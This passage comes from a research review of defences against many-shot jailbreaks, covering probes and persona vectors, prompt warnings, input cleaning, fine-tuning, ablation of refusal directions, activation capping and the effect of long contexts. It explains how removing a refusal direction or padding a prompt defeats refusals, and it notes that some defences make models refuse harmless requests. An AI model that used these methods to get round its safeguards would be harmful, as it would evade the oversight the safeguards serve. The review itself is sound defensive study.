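In most texts, the evidence goes back and forth. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed such changes while the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 read short stories. Several of them had worked on *Belief Dynamics*, so this is an extension by the same group more than an independent check. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds some trapped creatures and frees them. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model how happy the story was on a scale from 0 to 10, and did the same for sadness, fear and three other emotions.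 They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

y = (1/10) Σᵢ i · p(i)

so that y lies between 0 and 1. They call the resulting sequence a belief trajectory. For the story of the boy, happiness falls when he does and recovers at the end.

The researchers then gave the model the story alone, with no question about emotions, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activations at the end of each sentence. On 500 stories not used in training, the typical error was 0.09 for both emotions and genres, a little under one point on the original scale, and 0.11 for a mixed collection of unrelated concepts. The model had therefore computed much of its later answer before receiving the question.

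The raw probes were miscalibrated, meaning their predictions were systematically off. The researchers corrected most of this with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the rating that usually goes with it and never reverses the order of two scores. Without such a correction, a probe might reliably show that one story is sadder than another but give the wrong level for both. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold would then raise it too early or too late. A high correlation doesn't rule out this problem, because it doesn't change when all the predictions are too high by the same amount.

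However, isotonic regression can't correct a probe whose scores have reversed, because it preserves their order. Lampinen and colleagues saw this kind of reversal. They also tried a method that finds a truth direction without labelled answers. After a long conversation, this method often did worse than chance, even on general facts, which their main probes still handled well. A correction learned from short stories might also fail on other kinds of text.

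The probes only estimate the rating the model would give at the current point in the story. They don't predict the next sentence or a future shift in behaviour. Using them as an early warning would require evidence that their readings start to change before the behaviour does.

Steering along the probes' directions worked only when the researchers steered across a span of seven layers. When they steered at a single layer, the change disappeared a few layers later. Vectors computed as a difference of averages, such as those for personas, did work at a single layer. So a direction can be good for reading a belief but less effective for changing it.

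Steering towards one emotion also affected others. Making the model rate stories as sadder raised its anger ratings and lowered its happiness ratings. The size of these side effects was related to how similar the model's representations of the two emotions were. The belief-dynamics equation cannot represent such effects because it includes only a persona and its complement. If personas are related in the same way, evidence for narcissism may also be evidence for psychopathy.

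### Which heads wrote the direction

It would be natural to connect persona vectors with function vectors. But researchers choose the heads that make up a function vector, whereas a persona vector comes from the residual stream and combines everything that earlier components added:

v = Σ (differences in head outputs) + Σ (differences in perceptron outputs)

Very different sets of contributions can add up to the same total, so a persona vector could predict a model's behaviour perfectly without providing any information about which heads produced it.

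Izawa and colleagues tried to recover that information for six personas in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, the persona direction changed gradually through the early layers, shifted sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed almost the same. Steering the output of that layer brought out the persona strongly, while steering the outputs of the perceptrons had little effect.

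They then scored each head in the layer by how much it contributed to the layer's overall persona direction:

sᵢ = cᵢ · Σⱼ cⱼ

where cᵢ is the difference that head i adds to the residual stream when the persona is present. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all the personas, and steering them alone raised the trait scores considerably.

This is a step towards tracing a direction to its sources, but it doesn't show that those sources are function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, while Izawa and colleagues chose them by the direction of their output under a system prompt, so a head might meet one criterion and not the other. Izawa and colleagues' result also concerns the effects of steering the heads. Testing whether the model needs these heads to adopt a persona from examples would require ablation.

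The location of the persona also seems to depend partly on the method. In *Belief Dynamics*, steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama and layer 14 in Qwen, so the two studies' results are close for one model and six layers apart for the other. One study measured yes-or-no answers and the other measured open replies, and the two kinds of response may rely on different parts of a model. To link the persona heads to many-shot prompting, researchers could track the heads' contributions as the number of examples grows, then disable them and see whether the turning point moves.

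### From a smaller model to a larger one

Developers would most like to predict a larger model's behaviour by testing a small one. None of these studies has done this. The equation in *Belief Dynamics* fits Llama 3.1 70B as well as the 8-billion-weight version, but the researchers had to refit all four constants to the larger model's behaviour.

The constants could hardly have carried over unchanged, because the larger model took on the personas after a few examples, while the smaller ones often needed more. A forecast for the larger model based on the smaller Llama's constants would have put the turning point too late, which is the more dangerous error because the behaviour would shift before anyone expected it. The comparison also fits the idea that larger models are easier to influence with examples, though it involves only two sizes. The earlier turning point could come from a higher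 b, a higher γ or both.

Directions in activation space don't transfer directly either, because each model has its own activations, so researchers must extract the directions again for each one. But models may share some structure. Lu and colleagues looked for the main dimensions along which their 275 roles differ in each of three models from different companies. The first dimension, which runs from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The second was similar in Qwen and Llama but less so in Gemma, and the third differed more. A monitor for departures from the assistant persona might therefore be easier to rebuild in a new model than a monitor for a specific trait.

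*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) takes a more general approach, training a separate network to forecast the average activations of a whole reply before the model generates the first token. The forecasts retain information about the model's behaviour and work on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. But each network is specific to one layer of one model, one conversation format and one rule for choosing tokens. Another language model labelled the behaviour, with little checking against human judgement. The forecasts cover only the first reply. Applying them to longer interactions and using them for monitoring remain future work.

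Existing methods are enough for a modest first test of transfer from a smaller model to a larger one. One could measure the constant b on the larger model without any examples, keep γ and α from the smaller model, and predict the larger model's turning point. Adding the examples afterward would show how far off the prediction was.

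## Defences and what they cost

Forecasting a shift in behaviour is useful mainly if developers can then prevent it. They can add text to the prompt, retrain the model or change its activations while it runs. A lasting defence has to flatten the curve, not just delay the shift. Judging a defence also requires a test on many-shot prompts and a check that the model can still learn useful tasks from examples. Most studies omit the test or the check, or both.

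### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

The simplest defences edit the prompt before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. Anil and colleagues tried two of them on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and many-shot prompts with 8 to 205 examples. In one, they put 20 other harmful questions at the front of the prompt, each followed by a refusal. In the other, they put a warning before the prompt and a short reminder after it. They warned the model that the question might be a trick but might also be harmless, so it should consider the intent behind the question.

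At 205 shots, the refusals reduced the rate of harmful replies from 61% to 54%, and the warnings reduced it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts. The paper's main text says the questions came from the deception category, while the appendix says they came from all categories. The appendix is probably right, because the main experiment's rate at 205 shots was 72.7% for deception but 59.2% on average, which is much closer to 61%.

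The Bayesian account may explain why the refusals did so little. Each refusal is evidence against the harmful behaviour, but the prompt contained only 20 refusals and 205 harmful examples. If each refusal cancelled one harmful example, the prompt would work like one with 185 examples, and the rates in the main experiment imply a drop of about three percentage points. The actual drop of seven points corresponds to about two cancelled examples per refusal, though with 256 questions some of it could be chance. On this account, refusals only delay the shift, and a developer would need more of them as prompts got longer, which Anil and colleagues consider impractical.

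The warnings worked much better, but the paper reports only success rates for them, so it is unclear whether they flattened the curve. If they only lowered the log-odds of a harmful reply by a constant, the fall from 61% to 2% means that constant was about 4.3. In the main experiment, the log-odds of the average rate rose by about 0.77 with each doubling of the number of shots. At that pace, returning to 61% would take between five and six more doublings, or roughly 10,000 examples. At the length of the original examples, that is about 3.5 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold, so the delay would be almost as good as a flat curve. The belief-dynamics equation implies a shorter delay, because its log-odds rise faster than this in long prompts.

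Anil and colleagues did not test how the warnings affect the model's usefulness. A model given a warning with every prompt might refuse more harmless requests, or be less likely to follow unusual examples that a user has good reason to include, such as film reviews with flipped labels. Adding a warning takes little work, so this would be easy to test on a current model.

### Cleaning the input and fine-tuning

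Chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking. A company that hosts a model can remove these tokens from user input, so that examples in the prompt no longer look like the model's own earlier replies. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this cleaning on Llama 3.1 8B, both alone and together with their fine-tuning on many-shot prompts. To simulate an attacker's response to the cleaning, they used prompts with imitation labels in place of the real tokens.

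They had the model answer 100 questions from each of four sets, and two language models judged whether the answers were appropriate. The prompts contained 48 shots, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of appropriate answers, averaged over the two judges.

| Questions | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
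| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults, where the judges also disagreed considerably (27% and 46%). It also did not flatten every curve, as the slope stayed at −0.013 for insults and −0.022 for set 1, although nearly all the answers to set 1 were appropriate. On set 1, cleaning seems to have kept harmful answers rare up to 48 shots without stopping the examples from making such answers more likely.

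With both defences, the slope was slightly positive for every set except set 1, where it was −0.013. Set 1 was also the exception after fine-tuning alone. It is the only one of the three harmful sets that came from the same source as the training data, so unfamiliar requests can't explain why its curve kept falling.

Input cleaning may become less effective as models grow. Anil and colleagues found that changing the labels moved the intercept for a Claude model but left the exponent about the same. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted partly because it was too weak to interpret unfamiliar labels, and they expect fine-tuning to have a clearer advantage over cleaning in larger models. This fits the earlier measurement, in which activations at unrelated words moved within a few exchanges towards the role each word stood for.

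The checks on harmless behaviour were more thorough than in most studies of this kind. The test with strings of ones and zeros showed no loss of in-context learning. The researchers also tried 200 harmless requests that look harmful and 200 that really were harmful. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and it was no less likely to refuse the harmful ones. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which is not a significant difference.

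The drawback of fine-tuning appeared in long, harmless conversations. When the judges compared the two models' replies directly, they preferred the original model's in 52 to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in only 18 to 23%. Neither model had said anything inappropriate, but the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers think more varied conversations in the training data would fix this. The judges did prefer the fine-tuned model's refusals, which were less generic.

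A single artificial task is limited evidence that the model can still learn from examples in the prompt after the training. Predicting "evens" and "odds" has little in common with picking up a tone or a character from examples, which is closer to what the training taught the model to resist. A model that has learned to ignore examples of insults might also ignore a user's examples of blunt editorial comments. Testing whether the model still picks up useful styles from examples would show whether it does.

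Another version of the training flattened the curves even more. It also trained the model to predict some of the inappropriate answers in the examples, which the researchers hoped would help the model distinguish itself from the imitation assistant. Although their tests of the model's replies looked good, they abandoned this version because it might have taught the model to behave inappropriately.

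### More than one refusal direction

Instead of changing what a model reads, a developer can change how it represents refusal. Earlier research found that many models do this largely along one direction in the residual stream. It is the difference between two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Adding r to the activations on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. Removing it on a harmful prompt makes the model comply. To remove it, researchers subtract the part of the activation h that lies along r:

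h′ = h − (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed this direction from four models, and the rate of harmful replies to plain requests rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. They also found that six kinds of jailbreak all tended to reduce activation along the direction, by up to 83%. They call a model fail-open if losing one component is enough to disable its refusals.

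Their remedy is to train the model to refuse in several ways, so that it fails closed. Each round of training begins with a search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The researchers then remove that direction and all the earlier ones at once:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. With these directions gone, they train the model to refuse harmful prompts, which forces it to find another way. A second part of the training penalises changes in its answers to harmless prompts, for which nothing is removed. They ran ten such rounds and kept the version that resisted best on a separate set of prompts.

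The table shows the average success rate of the six jailbreaks and how often the model complied with 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after | Compliance, before | Compliance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
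| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The protection is strong, but its side effects vary between models. In two of the five, compliance with these borderline requests fell by about 25 percentage points. Compliance with ordinary instructions stayed above 96% in all five, and scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. An existing method that trains against disturbed activations was almost as effective against jailbreaks, with an average success rate for attacks of 2.1% compared with 1.6%, but its models refused more harmless requests.

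Tests on Llama 3 8B suggest that the extra directions provide some redundancy. Removing all ten raised the rate of harmful replies only to 1%, compared with 97% in a version trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. But the last five directions were hardly active on harmful prompts, and a new search on the finished model found a direction whose removal still produced harmful replies in 17% of cases.

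None of the six jailbreaks used many-shot prompts, and Coalson and Hong did not check whether the models could still learn from examples. The nearest evidence is a test in which the model's reply already began with words of agreement. After training, the Gemma and Qwen models continued with a harmful reply at most 5.5% of the time, but Llama 3 8B did so 83.5 to 87.5% of the time. A many-shot prompt also shows an assistant that has already agreed, though in earlier replies, so it would be risky to assume that the Llama model's extra directions would protect it from many-shot prompts.

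Redundancy might also delay a many-shot jailbreak without preventing it. Suppose a model has five independent refusal directions and a prompt has a 50% chance of overcoming each one. All five then fail in only about 3% of cases. If a longer prompt raises the chance to 95%, all five fail in about 77% of cases. Assuming independence is optimistic, since the same examples act on every direction.

### A floor under the assistant persona

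Lu and colleagues, who identified the axis between the default assistant and other roles, developed a different kind of intervention. They call it activation capping, although for this axis it sets a minimum. If v is a vector of length 1 that points towards the assistant and τ is the minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ at 2, an activation whose component along v is 3 stays as it is. If the component is 0.5, the rule adds 1.5v, raising the component to 2. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

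Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount, so enough examples can offset it, whereas capping sets a floor that stays the same however many examples the prompt contains. If the shift depended entirely on this direction, capping could flatten the curve. But the examples could also change behaviour through other directions, or through layers after the capped ones.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. They applied it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

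A reduction of 60% still leaves many harmful replies. Without capping, the persona prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models in the study, so the rate with capping is probably between a quarter and just over a third. The prompts contained instructions to adopt a persona rather than a long series of examples, so the results don't show whether capping would change the exponent of a many-shot curve.

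The four benchmarks also don't test the abilities that capping is most likely to affect. A cap on this axis restricts harmless roles such as the angel as much as it restricts the demon. A novelist who supplies thirty facts about a character and wants the model to speak as that character is using in-context learning legitimately. The minimum is also close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably adjusts many replies that have nothing wrong with them.

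### Removing a task vector

A defence based on task vectors could be more selective. Developers would calculate the vector for the unwanted behaviour from many-shot prompts that show it, then detect or remove that vector before the model replies. The attention heads would keep working, so the model could still build a vector for a harmless task such as "give the capital". Disabling the heads would be much cruder, because many harmless tasks rely on the same small set of function-vector heads. Harmful behaviour spread to topics that the examples did not cover, so a defence based on one vector might work for many kinds of request.

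How much this would cost depends on how similar the vectors are. Let u be a vector of length 1 along the unwanted task, and w the vector for a useful one. Removing u shortens w to

‖w′‖ = ‖w‖ √(1 − c²)

where c is the cosine similarity of u and w. If c is 0.3, the useful vector keeps 95% of its length. If c is 0.8, it keeps only 60%. Capitals and insults are probably quite different, but complying with a harmful request has much in common with answering a harmless one. Removing "answer whatever the user asks" could therefore weaken ordinary helpfulness.

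The vector might also fail to capture the behaviour. Some tasks that a model learns from examples don't fit into a single vector, and a long reply may involve several representations that form at different points. Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector would have the same weakness as other steering. Removing the whole component along the vector would avoid that weakness but not the other problems.

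Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering the model with vectors meant to help it distinguish its own text from the user's. At the many layers and strengths they tested, the steering was either too weak to affect the jailbreak or strong enough to disrupt normal in-context processing as well. Including the vectors in fine-tuning did not reliably improve on fine-tuning alone. These vectors represented speakers, not tasks, so the results don't rule out a task-vector defence.

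Detection would be less risky than removal, because it leaves the activations unchanged. A classifier can often identify the task from activations at tokens where inserting a vector would have no effect. The main drawback would be false alarms. A moderation team might give a model hundreds of harmful messages as examples of what to flag, and a monitor would have to distinguish this from a prompt that encourages the model to write such messages. One could start by measuring how similar the task vectors are for the two kinds of prompt, which doesn't require generating any harmful replies.

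### Whether length alone weakens refusals

A defence aimed at the examples will miss part of the problem if long prompts weaken refusals whatever they contain. Kim and colleagues' results suggested that length matters, but their prompts still included examples. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) separated length from examples by adding 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks for agents. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, and none of it was meant to show an assistant complying.

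Refusal rates changed in different directions across models. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and was much lower at that length. Its final rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but half the starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5 refused very often at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more often as the prompt approached its maximum length.

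Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it had largely lost the ability to carry out any task. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the additional refusals. A researcher who counts only refusals could mistake a model that has become less capable for one that has become safer or more dangerous.

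The content of a long prompt also matters. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, gave 16 models 1,543 risky instructions, each with documents on the same subject that averaged 5,424 words. They placed each instruction once before the documents and once after, and counted a case as safe only if both replies were safe. Without the documents, there was only one reply to judge, so this scoring lowers the safety rate with documents even if the documents have no effect. The last column of the table therefore shows the safety rate expected if each reply were as likely to be safe as a reply without documents and the two replies were independent.

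| Model | Safe without documents | Safe with documents | Expected from scoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |

The scoring could account for most of the drop in the larger Llama model, but not in the smaller one. Two replies to the same instruction are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true effect of the scoring is probably smaller. In both families the larger model lost less safety than the smaller one, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were generally easier to influence through a long context. Lu, Cheng and colleagues also report that relevant content and greater length both increased the risk. All their models date from 2024 or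 earlier, and their documents are short by current standards.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 newer models with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and treats length itself as a possible cause of weaker refusals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists long context among the capabilities tested. A high score on such a test would show that the model can use a long prompt, but not that it refuses reliably within one.

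Researchers could separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of learning by replacing the harmful examples with harmless text of the same length and keeping the final request. If refusals weaken equally with both prompts, the examples are not responsible, and removing their task vector would not help. The comparison should also include a harmless task at each length, so that a model that no longer understands the request isn't counted as safe.
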